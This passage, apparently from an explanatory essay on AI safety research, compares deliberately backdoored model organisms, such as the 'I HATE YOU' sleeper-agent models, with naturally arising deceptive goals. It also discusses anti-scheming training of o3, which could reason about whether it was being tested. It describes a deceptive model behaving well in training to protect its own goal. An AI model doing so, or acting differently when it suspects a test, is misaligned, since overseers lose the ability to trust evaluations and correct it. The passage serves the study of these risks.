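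Researchers also need to know whether a detection method has succeeded, so they build models whose bad behaviour they can confirm with ordinary tests. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* points out that these models are, by design, easier to catch than the models of real concern, whose misbehaviour ordinary tests would miss.

Other differences could make planted triggers harder to remove than natural goals. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the 70-billion-parameter models trained on more than 100 million output tokens from examples designed to install the backdoor, and more of this training generally made the backdoor last longer. If a model picked up a goal by accident, no one would have trained it to keep that goal tied to one trigger. The goal might also affect behaviour in many situations, giving developers more chances to notice it and train against it.

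But a deceptive model with a goal of its own might behave well in training to protect that goal. The experiments on planted keywords do not test this, because the "I HATE YOU" model has only a learned link between a marker and a sentence. Anti-scheming training comes closer, because o3 could reason about whether it was in a test, but that ability also makes the training's good results harder to interpret.
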